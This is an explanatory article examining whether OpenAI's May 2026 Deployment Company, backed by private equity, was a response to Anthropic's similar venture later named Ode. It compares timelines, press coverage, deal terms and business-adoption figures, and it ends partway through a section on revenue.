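# Was OpenAI's Deployment Company a Response to Anthropic's Private-Equity-Backed Services Venture?

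## What OpenAI and Anthropic announced in May 2026

On May 11, 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) to send engineers into other organizations and build AI systems there. Much of its money came from private-equity firms. A week earlier, on May 4, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced a similar company, also backed by private equity, which took the name Ode with Anthropic in July.

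The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* called the new company's structure "part response to Anthropic". Other outlets gave the order of events without stating a cause. CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own* described OpenAI as "following on the heels" of its rival, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* said the move "follows a similar arrangement by Anthropic". The order is also open to dispute. In early May, The Next Web's article on Anthropic's deal, *Anthropic and Wall Street are building a $1.5bn pipeline into private equity*, said that OpenAI's DeployCo "arrived first".

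OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, first succeeded with consumers, but by May 2026 its users also included more than one million businesses. Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, makes the Claude AI models and has long sold mainly to businesses. Both companies were losing money that spring while preparing to sell shares to the public, as PBS reported in *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*. Both therefore had good reason to want more paying business customers.

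### Forward deployed engineers

A business can buy access to a model in minutes, but getting useful work out of it takes much longer because the model is not connected to the firm's data, other software or procedures.

A forward deployed engineer (FDE) is an outside engineer who works on site at a company and builds software around how its staff do their jobs. For example, a plumbing-supply wholesaler might receive a few hundred orders a day by email. A clerk reads each one, works out which part the customer means, checks the stock in one program, looks up the customer's discount in another and types the order into a third. A language model can read the emails well enough, but someone has to connect it to the stock and price systems, decide which orders a person should still check, test the system on last month's orders, and repair it when a supplier renumbers its catalogue. The wholesaler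 may have only one IT person, who is already busy. An FDE would do this work, sitting with the clerks to learn how they handle orders.

People on the Anthropic side of the deals described the shortage in similar terms. Nicholas Lin, who heads Anthropic's products for financial services, told Axios that there was "a big gap" between what AI can do and the value customers get from it (*OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*). Anthropic already had an in-house team helping customers, but that team could grow only so far. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs, an investor in Anthropic's venture, told CNBC that "having the model alone doesn't change your workflows", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI establish joint ventures on Wall Street* (2026). Lin and Nachmann both had a commercial interest, but Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology careers site Dice, gave much the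 same account in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026), saying that companies buy powerful models and then struggle to connect them to their own data and systems.

The job title comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, armed forces and large corporations. In *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, a post on the blog of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hollands (2026) dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave it to the engineers who fitted its software to customers' needs, traditionally a low-status job. Hollands considers the renaming shrewd. In a job advertisement, *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*, Palantir says it pioneered the position itself, and promises recruits small teams that run a customer's project from start to finish.

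By 2026 much of the industry had adopted the idea. Fore cites figures from the labor-data firm Lightcast showing that advertisements for forward deployed engineers between January and August rose more than 1,000% from the same months of 2025, while all technology job advertisements grew 13%. The median advertised salary was above $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. Microsoft, Meta and Google were also hiring for the role. Some of that growth came after May, and the two launches may have contributed to it. But the method was about fifteen years old by then, and OpenAI described DeployCo as extending work it already did. The companies' shared decision to send engineers to customers is therefore weak evidence that either copied the other.

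### Private equity and its many doors

The choice of investors was the less familiar part of both plans. A private-equity firm pools money from pension funds and other investors and uses it to buy companies. It influences how their managers run them, then sells them some years later, aiming to make a profit. The companies an investment firm owns or backs are called its portfolio companies.

Suppose a private-equity firm owns the plumbing wholesaler and sixty other businesses. An AI company that wanted them all as customers would ordinarily have to persuade each company's managers separately, and most of those managers have never bought anything like this. If the owner is a partner, it can introduce the AI company's engineers to every business it holds, and managers have reason to listen to the people who appoint their board. What the engineers learn at the first wholesaler may also save time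 at the next distributor. According to Axios, Anthropic's venture was also meant to produce "templates" that could be reused across firms.

Buyout firms, which buy whole companies or controlling stakes, have their own motive for wanting those companies to adopt AI, since they plan to sell them. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites earlier Fortune reporting that 85% of buyers now consider AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value a company. That figure covers only finance departments, but it helps explain why a buyout firm might press a company's managers to adopt AI before a sale.

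OpenAI said its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Anthropic and its partners described a network of "hundreds of companies". These businesses are potential customers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a portfolio company that had agreed to buy anything.

Reporters generally called both businesses joint ventures, meaning companies that two or more parties set up and finance together. OpenAI and Anthropic did not use the term in their announcements. It fits Anthropic's venture fairly well, but DeployCo's ownership makes it closer to an OpenAI subsidiary with outside shareholders.

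### Anthropic's announcement of May 4

Anthropic presented its venture in a notice on its own website, *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), and in a joint press release with its partners. The founding partners alongside Anthropic were Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, both private-equity investors, and the bank Goldman Sachs. The other backers that Anthropic named were:

- Apollo Global Management, General Atlantic and Leonard Green, all investment firms
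- GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves
- Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm

The new company had no name yet. When Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the name Ode on July 15, it listed Goldman Sachs among the wider group of investors, no longer among the founding partners.

The venture's stated purpose was to bring Claude into the central operations of mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. Anthropic argued that such companies stand to gain from AI but lack the staff to build and run it. The venture's engineers would work beside Anthropic's. In the joint release, Anthropic (2026) and its partners described the firm as "a standalone entity" whose first customers would include the investors' portfolio companies and independent businesses. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said the firm would help relieve one of the main bottlenecks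 in business adoption of AI by increasing the number of skilled people who can install it.

Anthropic presented the new firm as adding capacity to its existing partner network, which the firm would join. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC already install Claude for very large customers, and Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, called such partnerships "central" to how Claude reaches them. Lichtenberg instead saw the deal as putting Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. Both can be right, since a consultancy may welcome Anthropic's help with a multinational and still lose a mid-sized client to the new firm.

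### OpenAI's announcement of May 11

OpenAI (2026) gave much more detail about ownership and money. OpenAI would own a majority of DeployCo and control it. DeployCo would start with more than $4 billion of investment to spend on expansion and on buying other firms. Its first purchase, the consulting firm Tomoro, would bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

OpenAI counted 19 partners and named 15 of them:

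- TPG, a private-equity firm, as leader
- Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-lead founding partners
- the banks Goldman Sachs and BBVA, the investment firms Warburg Pincus, WCAS, Goanna, Emergence Capital and B Capital, and SoftBank Corp., all as founding partners
- Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey & Company, which are consulting and systems-integration firms, as further investors

(Bain Capital and Bain & Company are separate businesses.) One of the four unnamed partners may be the investment firm Dragoneer. On May 4, SiliconANGLE included it among OpenAI's backers, citing a Bloomberg report, but OpenAI's list a week later did not.

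OpenAI said DeployCo would help organizations build AI systems they can rely on every day in their most important work, and it did not limit this to mid-sized companies. It described DeployCo as a standalone business unit, so that it could work at its own pace, and also as "an extension of OpenAI", so that customers would stay close to OpenAI's researchers and product teams. OpenAI said it was acting because the next stage of business AI depends on how well companies use the technology. It did not mention Anthropic, but this is no evidence either way, because companies seldom name a competitor as their reason for doing something. Kachwala and Vinn (2026) made their own comparison in *OpenAI creates new unit with $4 billion investment*, which reported the launch alongside Anthropic's strong sales to businesses.

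### What the press added

Several of the best-known facts about the two ventures come from news reports rather than from either company's announcement. The $1.5 billion figure often given for Anthropic's venture comes from the Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter on May 3, the day before the announcement. Reuters repeated the figure in *Anthropic nears $1.5 billion AI joint venture with Wall Street firms* (2026) but noted that it could not immediately verify the report. Most of what is known about ownership and investors' terms comes from Axios, first in *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) and then in *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

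| | Stated by the company | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's venture: money | No sum | About $1.5 billion (Reuters, from the Wall Street Journal) |
| Anthropic's venture: ownership | A standalone firm; no shares given | Anthropic a minority shareholder, level with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman (Axios) |
| DeployCo: money | More than $4 billion of initial investment | $4 billion, on top of a $10 billion valuation (Axios) |
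| DeployCo: ownership | OpenAI holds a majority and has control | OpenAI itself investing around $500 million (Axios) |
| DeployCo: investors' terms | Nothing | A guaranteed minimum return and a cap on profits (Axios) |

The $1.5 billion figure comes from press reports, but it is probably about right. Axios gave the same sum on May 5, drawing on several sources, and no competing figure appeared in later coverage. Lichtenberg describes it as committed capital, which means investors have promised the money and may pay it in over several years.

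Reports also differed on what DeployCo's $10 billion figure meant. Semafor, in *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026), called it a $10 billion venture, and SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI and its partners planned to put in as much as $10 billion. Axios later reported that the $10 billion was a pre-money valuation, the value placed on the company before the new investment. The $4 billion in new money brings the total to the $14 billion in the headline.

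The two ventures differ most in ownership. OpenAI controls DeployCo. Anthropic, if the reporting is correct, holds a stake about equal to that of each of its two lead partners and cannot outvote the two combined. Axios also reported that investors in either venture could not invest in the other, with a possible exception for Goldman Sachs, a bank that both companies wanted for their stock-market listings. On May 11, Axios identified Goldman Sachs as the only backer of both ventures.

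On May 5, six days before OpenAI's launch, Axios reported that both companies had already completed their deals and that OpenAI's formal announcement was expected later in the month.

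## Whether OpenAI's launch was a response to Anthropic

OpenAI had finished its deal before it announced anything, yet its announcement did come a week after Anthropic's. Whether that makes DeployCo a response depends on what a person means by the word. It can stand for at least four claims, and they need different evidence:

- OpenAI announced its venture later than Anthropic. Dates settle this, provided everyone agrees on which event to date: the first talks, the first news story, the signing of the investors or the public launch.
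- OpenAI's venture resembles Anthropic's. A comparison of the two is enough to establish this, but it cannot show who copied whom, and both companies may have taken the idea from somebody else.
- OpenAI set up its venture because of Anthropic. This is a claim about motive. It calls for documents or testimony from the people who made the decision, or at least some sign that OpenAI had no such plan until it heard of Anthropic's.
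- OpenAI already had a plan but changed its terms or timing because of Anthropic. To show this, one would need to see the plan before and after Anthropic acted, and have a reason to think that Anthropic caused the difference.

Anyone who claims that Anthropic motivated OpenAI or changed its plans also has to say what OpenAI was reacting to. It could be the May 4 announcement, the talks Anthropic had been holding for at least two months, or Anthropic's success in selling Claude to businesses, which did not depend on private equity. Most of the evidence for a response concerns Anthropic's sales.

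### From the first reports to the launch

Anthropic's plan reached the press first. On March 11, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing a joint venture with several private-equity firms, including Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. The venture would sell Claude to companies the firms backed and help install it, much as Palantir does with its own software. Reuters relayed the story the same day but could not verify it. The Information also reported that Anthropic's dispute with the US government over limits on the military's use of its AI had affected the talks for a time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled the company a supply chain risk.

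Five days later, on March 16, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in "advanced talks" with TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. Under the plan, the investors would commit about $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $10 billion, TPG would put in the most, and all four firms would get board seats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) gave the same two sums that day. OpenAI launched DeployCo on essentially those figures eight weeks later.

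OpenAI would not discuss the joint venture with Reuters, but Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said in a statement that OpenAI was "building a deployment arm that works directly with enterprises and partners" and would share more once it had settled the details. She described the arm as a companion to Frontier Alliances, a program from February in which OpenAI's forward deployed engineers work alongside consultancies such as McKinsey and Accenture. After Reuters broke the news, Simo also posted about the plan on X. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Courts Private-Equity Firms, Ads Showing Initial Intent*, she wrote that companies had a "ton of urgency" to adopt AI and that OpenAI was "sprinting to meet that demand". Simo confirmed neither the investors nor the sums, but her statement is still the most important item in the chronology because it put OpenAI's plan for a deployment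 arm on the record seven weeks before Anthropic announced its venture.

The two March stories do not establish that Anthropic began first, because reporters can learn of private talks early in one negotiation and late in another. Reuters had four sources for OpenAI's talks but only one for Anthropic's, who cautioned that the figures might change and that nobody had reached a final agreement. OpenAI therefore seems to have been closer to a deal in mid-March. It may have started earlier, or it may have started later and moved faster, especially if the Pentagon dispute delayed Anthropic by some weeks. Neither company appears to have said when it first approached an investor.

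On March 23, Reuters reported that OpenAI was offering investors "a sweeter deal than rival Anthropic", with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to its newest models (*OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

OpenAI then moved Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, to special projects, including "a potential joint venture with private equity firms", according to a staff memo described in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), published on April 3. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was negotiating to put about $200 million of its own money into a venture that might raise up to $1 billion from buyout firms. The venture had no final terms or announced timetable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to invest $200m in private equity venture*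 (2026).

OpenAI's plan was further along by April 22, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture*. The venture now had the nickname DeployCo, had been formed as a Delaware company, and had Lightcap as its manager. It had begun hiring its own staff to work alongside people on loan from OpenAI. People familiar with the deal expected the funding round to close in early May.

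On Sunday, May 3, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was close to finishing its deal, now worth about $1.5 billion. On Monday, May 4, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had raised more than $4 billion from 19 investors. TechCrunch's article *Anthropic and OpenAI are both launching joint ventures for enterprise AI services* placed Bloomberg's story "mere hours before" Anthropic's announcement. Lichtenberg had published an article on that announcement by 10:37 a.m. New York time, so Bloomberg's story must have come out overnight or early that morning.

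The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) stated that OpenAI had confirmed the deal, but The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* attributed Bloomberg's information to an anonymous source. The Decoder's account is more specific and probably right. OpenAI published its own announcement on May 11.

### How reporters described the order

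On May 4, some outlets described Anthropic as following OpenAI. The Next Web ran the subheading "OpenAI got there first, but smaller", although its own article gave figures of $4 billion for OpenAI's venture and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's. The article also said OpenAI had announced DeployCo in April, but that month's news had come from the press and unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI now agree on one thing* said of Anthropic's announcement that "the move follows OpenAI's" venture.

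If these phrases mean that Anthropic was answering the news about OpenAI, the timing does not support them. The Wall Street Journal reported on Sunday evening that Anthropic might announce its deal as soon as Monday, and Bloomberg's story on OpenAI's money came out after that. Anthropic and its partners cannot have arranged a deal of this size in the few hours between Bloomberg's story and their announcement.

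Other coverage that day did not describe either company as moving first. Axios wrote that they "have both been working to launch" joint ventures, and Semafor described two rivals "racing to win over more enterprise customers". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the two companies seemed to be in "parade-style lockstep with the way they keep mirroring each other's actions". Mueller came closer than most to claiming that one company's actions prompted the other's, but he described the mirroring as mutual, which does not support the idea that OpenAI in particular was the follower.

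A week later, coverage now placed OpenAI second. CRN and Constellation Research wrote of OpenAI following its rival, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch AI Deployment Arms to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Chandler, 2026) described OpenAI's announcement as "coming a week after" Anthropic's. Chandler's description of the timing is accurate, but it does not show why OpenAI acted. On motive, the article says that both companies needed more revenue to cover their losses.

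In a similarly careful Reuters report on May 11, Kachwala and Vinn wrote that OpenAI's venture "also comes as rival Anthropic enjoys strong success" with businesses. They claimed only that the two were happening at the same time, though a reader may well take this as a hint of a connection. Axios called Anthropic's venture "a comparable effort" and reminded readers of its own report the previous week previewing OpenAI's launch.

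Within five weeks, The Next Web used nearly every framing of how the two ventures were related. On April 7 it reported that OpenAI was "in parallel discussions" with its own investors. Later that month, its article *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* described "a structured enterprise distribution race". In early May it wrote that OpenAI "got there first" and also called the two deals "mirror images". Its article on the formal launch then called DeployCo's structure "part response to Anthropic", the plainest causal claim in any of this coverage. But The Next Web had already described that structure in April, including the guaranteed return and the special voting shares that keep OpenAI in charge, so Anthropic's May 4 announcement cannot have produced it. The structure may have been a response to what Anthropic was offering investors in March.

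### The case for a response

The best argument for calling DeployCo a response has five premises, each with some truth to it: OpenAI launched after Anthropic, the two ventures are alike, OpenAI knew what Anthropic was planning, OpenAI was worried about Anthropic, and OpenAI changed its plans as a result.

OpenAI's formal launch came after Anthropic's, but a formal launch comes at the end of a long process, and some of what was new on May 11 looks like more than a week's work. The new details Axios picked out were that three consulting firms were investing and that OpenAI had already agreed to buy Tomoro. Companies do not usually negotiate a purchase in seven days, and Reuters had reported the week before that both ventures were in talks to acquire services companies. The Tomoro deal might have been unusually quick, since Tomoro's founders set it up in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI and the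 two sides knew each other well. Even so, it is hard to believe that nobody had discussed the sale before May 4.

The ventures are alike in their kind of investor, their method and their intended first customers. But reporters had described these features of both plans by mid-March, and neither company had to learn them from the other. The engineering method came from Palantir. Others were also using ownership to bring AI into companies. The Financial Times noted that the investment firms General Catalyst, Thrive Capital and Lightspeed, along with Jeff Bezos's start-up Project Prometheus, had been buying companies for this purpose or were planning to. The two ventures differ a good deal in ownership and in the terms for investors, where close similarities would have been stronger evidence of copying.

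The similarity between the two plans also doesn't show which company was responding to the other, and one could argue that Anthropic was the follower. Anthropic's plan changed more between March and May. Its reported size grew from roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and Anthropic's own contribution grew from about $200 million to about $300 million. The investment firm Permira, which Reuters had named in March as a party to the talks, was not on the list of backers that Anthropic published. All of these changes came after the press had reported OpenAI's $4 billion plan. They are weak evidence that Anthropic was responding, because deals often grow and lose participants during negotiation for unrelated reasons, but they are no weaker than the same sort of evidence about OpenAI.

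OpenAI could read about Anthropic's talks in the news from March 11, and it probably knew about them sooner, because the two companies were approaching the same small circle of investors. Reuters found at least two private-equity firms that had decided against both ventures, and Goldman Sachs eventually backed both. Investors in that position hear a great deal about each company's plans, so Anthropic would have learned about OpenAI's plans too. The dates count against the claim that OpenAI got the whole idea from Anthropic. OpenAI would have had only five days after The Information's story to devise a venture, bring four large investors into advanced talks, and work out a valuation and board seats. It could have heard the idea privately some months earlier, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it did.

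The best-supported point is that OpenAI was worried about Anthropic. In the week of Reuters' story on the joint venture, the Wall Street Journal reported that Simo had told a company-wide meeting to concentrate on coding and business customers. Quartz quoted Simo from that report as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had cited Anthropic's rise as a "wake-up call". Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) also linked the change of direction to Anthropic's gains. In April the Financial Times described DeployCo as "part of its effort to beat rival Anthropic". These accounts make it likely that Anthropic's success with businesses was one reason OpenAI put so much effort into selling to them, and DeployCo was a large part of that effort.

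This still doesn't show that Anthropic's venture played any part in OpenAI's launch. Simo's reported remarks were about Anthropic's standing with programmers and companies, which would have been the same without Anthropic's talks with Blackstone. The Financial Times itself linked DeployCo to the rivalry, but it didn't attribute that motive to anyone at OpenAI.

OpenAI had other reasons for the launch. Two of Reuters' sources said that a joint venture could absorb the high initial cost of sending engineers to customers, which would ease the pressure on either company's finances before it went public. It would also let the company report the results of this business separately, which might help in presenting it to investors. In April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told sales staff in a note that the biggest bottleneck was "whether companies can deploy" AI. That problem would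 have existed without any rival. OpenAI gave a similar explanation publicly in May, and the earlier note makes that explanation harder to dismiss as a cover story.

The March 23 article supports the claim that OpenAI's offer was more generous than Anthropic's, but not that OpenAI raised its offer after seeing Anthropic's, as the word "sweetens" in the headline suggests. Reuters had reported a week earlier that OpenAI was offering preferred equity, which pays its holders first and limits their losses, while Anthropic was offering common equity. So the guaranteed return may have been a new concession, or it may have been part of OpenAI's offer all along and only newly reported.

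There is nevertheless good reason to suspect Anthropic's influence here. The two companies were competing for investors, and Axios reported that a firm that joined one venture generally could not join the other. OpenAI therefore had to give buyout firms that could invest with Anthropic a reason to prefer DeployCo, and a guaranteed return is a strong one. This is the most plausible way in which OpenAI might have been responding to Anthropic's venture in particular.

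Another possible explanation is that investors asked for protection in exchange for giving up control, since OpenAI was keeping control of DeployCo through shares with extra votes. An earlier draft of OpenAI's offer, from before it knew about Anthropic's, would help decide between the two explanations, as would an investor's account of the negotiation.

### If Anthropic had stayed silent on May 4

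One test is whether OpenAI would have launched this company, on these terms and on May 11, if Anthropic and its partners had delayed their announcement until June and nothing else had changed. Reports from before May 4 provide much of the answer about the company and its terms.

| Feature of DeployCo | Reported before May 4 | At the launch on May 11 |
|---|---|---|
| New investment | About $4 billion (Reuters, March 16) | More than $4 billion (OpenAI) |
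| Pre-money valuation | About $10 billion (Reuters, March 16) | $10 billion (Axios) |
| Main investors | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield (Reuters, March 16) | The same four (OpenAI) |
| Guaranteed return | 17.5% (Khaleej Times, March 23) | 17.5% (Axios) |
| Control | OpenAI, with a majority and extra votes (Financial Times, April 22) | OpenAI, with a majority (OpenAI) |
| Acquisitions | OpenAI shares available to pay for them (Financial Times, April 22) | Agreement to buy Tomoro (OpenAI) |

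OpenAI would almost certainly have launched the company without Anthropic's announcement. By late April, OpenAI had registered DeployCo, put a senior executive in charge and started hiring, and DeployCo's investors were about to pay in. OpenAI could still have abandoned the project, as organizations sometimes do at that stage, but that was unlikely.

The main terms would have been the same too. The consulting firms are the only notable addition that earlier reports on the joint venture had not mentioned. Two of the three, McKinsey and Capgemini, had been working with OpenAI in Frontier Alliances since February, so their investment needs no special explanation. Reuters did not list Bain & Company among the four consultancies in that program, and OpenAI could conceivably have recruited it late, but that would not by itself show that OpenAI did so because of Anthropic.

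It is harder to tell whether Anthropic affected the launch date. The Financial Times had given early May for the closing of the funding round, which is separate from a public launch. On May 5 Axios expected the formal announcement later that month. May 11 fits, though it is toward the early end, and OpenAI may have moved the launch up to shorten the time Anthropic had the subject to itself. OpenAI had some reason to hurry, since Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's AI unit told Reuters in March that there was "a big race to lock in as much enterprise" as possible, because a company that has had a model fitted to its systems finds it much harder to switch to a competitor. But OpenAI could equally have picked May 11 because the Tomoro agreement was ready. A launch plan dated before May 4 would settle the question, but none is public.

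If the timing shows a response, the better evidence may be Bloomberg's story of May 4. By Sunday evening, anyone who followed the news knew that Anthropic would probably announce on Monday, so a person close to OpenAI who wanted to draw some attention away from Anthropic had an obvious reason to talk to a reporter that night. But the story could also have come out for more ordinary reasons. The round was due to close that week anyway, 19 investors knew about it, and the Wall Street Journal's story would have prompted reporters at other outlets to make calls. Because the source was anonymous, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

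The answer changes if Anthropic had never approached private equity at all, rather than just not announced its venture. OpenAI would probably still have built a deployment arm, given Frontier Alliances and its own statements about customers who could not put its models to use. But it would have been the only leading AI company making this offer to buyout firms, and it might have raised their money while promising them less.

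OpenAI's executives called Anthropic's rise a wake-up call. If Anthropic had also been a minor supplier to businesses, it is doubtful that OpenAI would have turned so firmly toward business customers in the spring of 2026. OpenAI would still have had people doing this kind of work, since Lightcap had overseen the hiring of dozens of forward deployed engineers. But it might have kept them on its own staff instead of raising $4 billion from outside investors to hire many more.

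## Whether Anthropic led OpenAI among business customers

OpenAI's leaders cited Anthropic's rise when they turned their company toward business customers, and much of the press assumed that Anthropic was ahead. In its March 16 story on OpenAI's talks with buyout firms, Reuters wrote that Anthropic was "widely seen as ahead of OpenAI", with stronger adoption among corporate clients. Reuters gave no source for this and no sales figure for Anthropic. Its only figures came from an unnamed person familiar with the talks, who said that businesses supplied $10 billion of OpenAI's $25 billion in annualized revenue at the end of February. (Annualized revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year.) On May 11, Reuters used milder wording, describing "rapid adoption" of Claude among businesses without saying which company was ahead.

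In the spring of 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI among business customers on some measures and OpenAI led on others. The possible measures include the number of paying customers, the share of business spending on AI models, total revenue from businesses, being the usual choice for a particular job such as programming, and growth rate.

### How many businesses paid each company

The best-known count comes from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and handles bill payments. Its economists count a Ramp customer as a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI in any month when it pays that company by card or invoice. In May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of businesses had paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% had paid OpenAI, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time.

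By Ramp's figures, OpenAI was still ahead in March, when Reuters credited Anthropic with stronger adoption. Ramp said Anthropic's share rose by 3.8 points in April and OpenAI's fell by 2.9, which puts their March shares at about 30.6% and 35.2%. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) also called OpenAI the "longtime leader", but said Anthropic was closing the gap quickly and had become the top choice of companies buying AI for the first time.

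Ramp then changed its method to capture more of what companies spend on the two vendors. Under the new method, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave Anthropic 41% and OpenAI 39.5% in May, from a sample of more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp said that Anthropic had gained 2.5 points that month and OpenAI had lost 0.1, so the revised April figures must have been about 38.5% and 39.6%. These figures suggest that OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April and that Anthropic passed it in May, the month in which both companies announced their ventures, although Ramp wrote that Anthropic "remained" the leader.

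Anthropic has stayed ahead since then. The July figures below come from *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), the September figures from Ramp's dashboard (Ramp, 2026), and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March, old method (calculated from April's changes) | 30.6% | 35.2% |
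| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April, new method (calculated from May's changes) | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | 41% | 39.5% |
| July | Almost 44% | About 40% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The number of paying firms is a poor measure of sales, because a firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions. In Ramp's May data, the median firm spent $11.38 per employee on AI that month, while the top 1% of firms spent about $7,450. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) concluded from the April count that Anthropic "now sells more B2B AI than OpenAI", but the count does not support that conclusion.

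Many customers paid both companies, so one vendor could gain a customer without the other losing one. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that used either vendor used both. If that held for April, about 23% of all businesses in the sample paid both, 12% paid only Anthropic and 9% paid only OpenAI.

Ramp's sample covers only the United States and misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and anything a company buys outside Ramp. It may also miss a business that gets Claude through Amazon's cloud service if the bill names only Amazon. Kitson notes that large corporations on other expense systems, such as American Express, are absent. When it started the index, Ramp (2025) accepted as "a fair criticism" that its customers are more likely than other firms to adopt AI, and it has since described them as "high-growth, fast-moving,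 tech-forward businesses". Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's September figure of 55.9% of businesses paying for any AI with the US Census Bureau's spring figure of 19.8% using it. The two figures measure different things, since the Census survey covers use during the previous two weeks, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

This skew probably helped Anthropic. Kharazian told TechCrunch, in an article reposted by AI Directory, that Anthropic was already ahead in finance, technology and professional services, which adopted AI early, while OpenAI still led in other industries by a shrinking margin. A sample with a larger share of ordinary businesses would therefore have shown OpenAI doing better in May, quite possibly still in first place.

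OpenAI was well ahead among very large companies. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 78% of these companies used OpenAI's models in live systems rather than trials. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts Anthropic at 44%, up 25% since May 2025. The executives gave their expectations for 2026, so the survey dates from the end of 2025 or soon after.

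A gap of 34 points is too wide to be chance, even in a sample of only 100 people. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, but it also cites a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data provider Yipit, in which OpenAI had around 85% and Anthropic about 55%. Anthropic was gaining quickly, but it would have needed extraordinary gains in a few months to overtake OpenAI among these companies by May.

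The companies' own totals also favor OpenAI, which claimed more than one million business customers in May. Anthropic claimed more than 300,000, according to Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Enterprise Deployment Unit as AI Vendor Race Shifts Toward Services*. These totals are hard to compare because a "business customer" could be a bank with 50,000 users or a single freelancer.

### Shares of spending on AI models

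The claim that Anthropic led in spending rests mostly on estimates from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic over several funding rounds. Menlo published two estimates in 2025 that measure different things.

Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. These shares measure use in live products, not spending. They are based on a survey of 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups that were building AI applications. With a sample that small, Anthropic's seven-point lead could be partly due to chance, and the survey excluded companies that only buy AI tools for their staff.

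Menlo's second estimate, in December, did measure spending. Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning* reports that it put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models in 2025 at 40%, up from 24% the year before, and OpenAI's at 27%, down from 50% in 2023. AIgazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* describes the sample as 500 US executives.

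Andreessen Horowitz surveyed large companies about their spending at almost the same time and found nearly the opposite. The companies spent about 56% of their model budgets on OpenAI, and their technology chiefs expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google.

So each investor's survey put the company it had invested in first. That is a reason to be wary of both, but much of the disagreement may come from surveying different companies. Kharazian found in November that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data accounted for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of this 1% were venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A start-up whose product runs on Claude can spend far more on models than a much larger manufacturer. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large corporations, so it left out many of the heaviest buyers,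 whose spending Menlo was trying to include.

Neither survey was done in the spring of 2026, and by then both companies' sales had changed a great deal.

### What each company earned from businesses

Anthropic said in April that its annualized revenue had reached $30 billion, and Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives $47 billion for late May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Both figures exceed OpenAI's $25 billion, of which $10 billion came from businesses, but the comparison has three problems.

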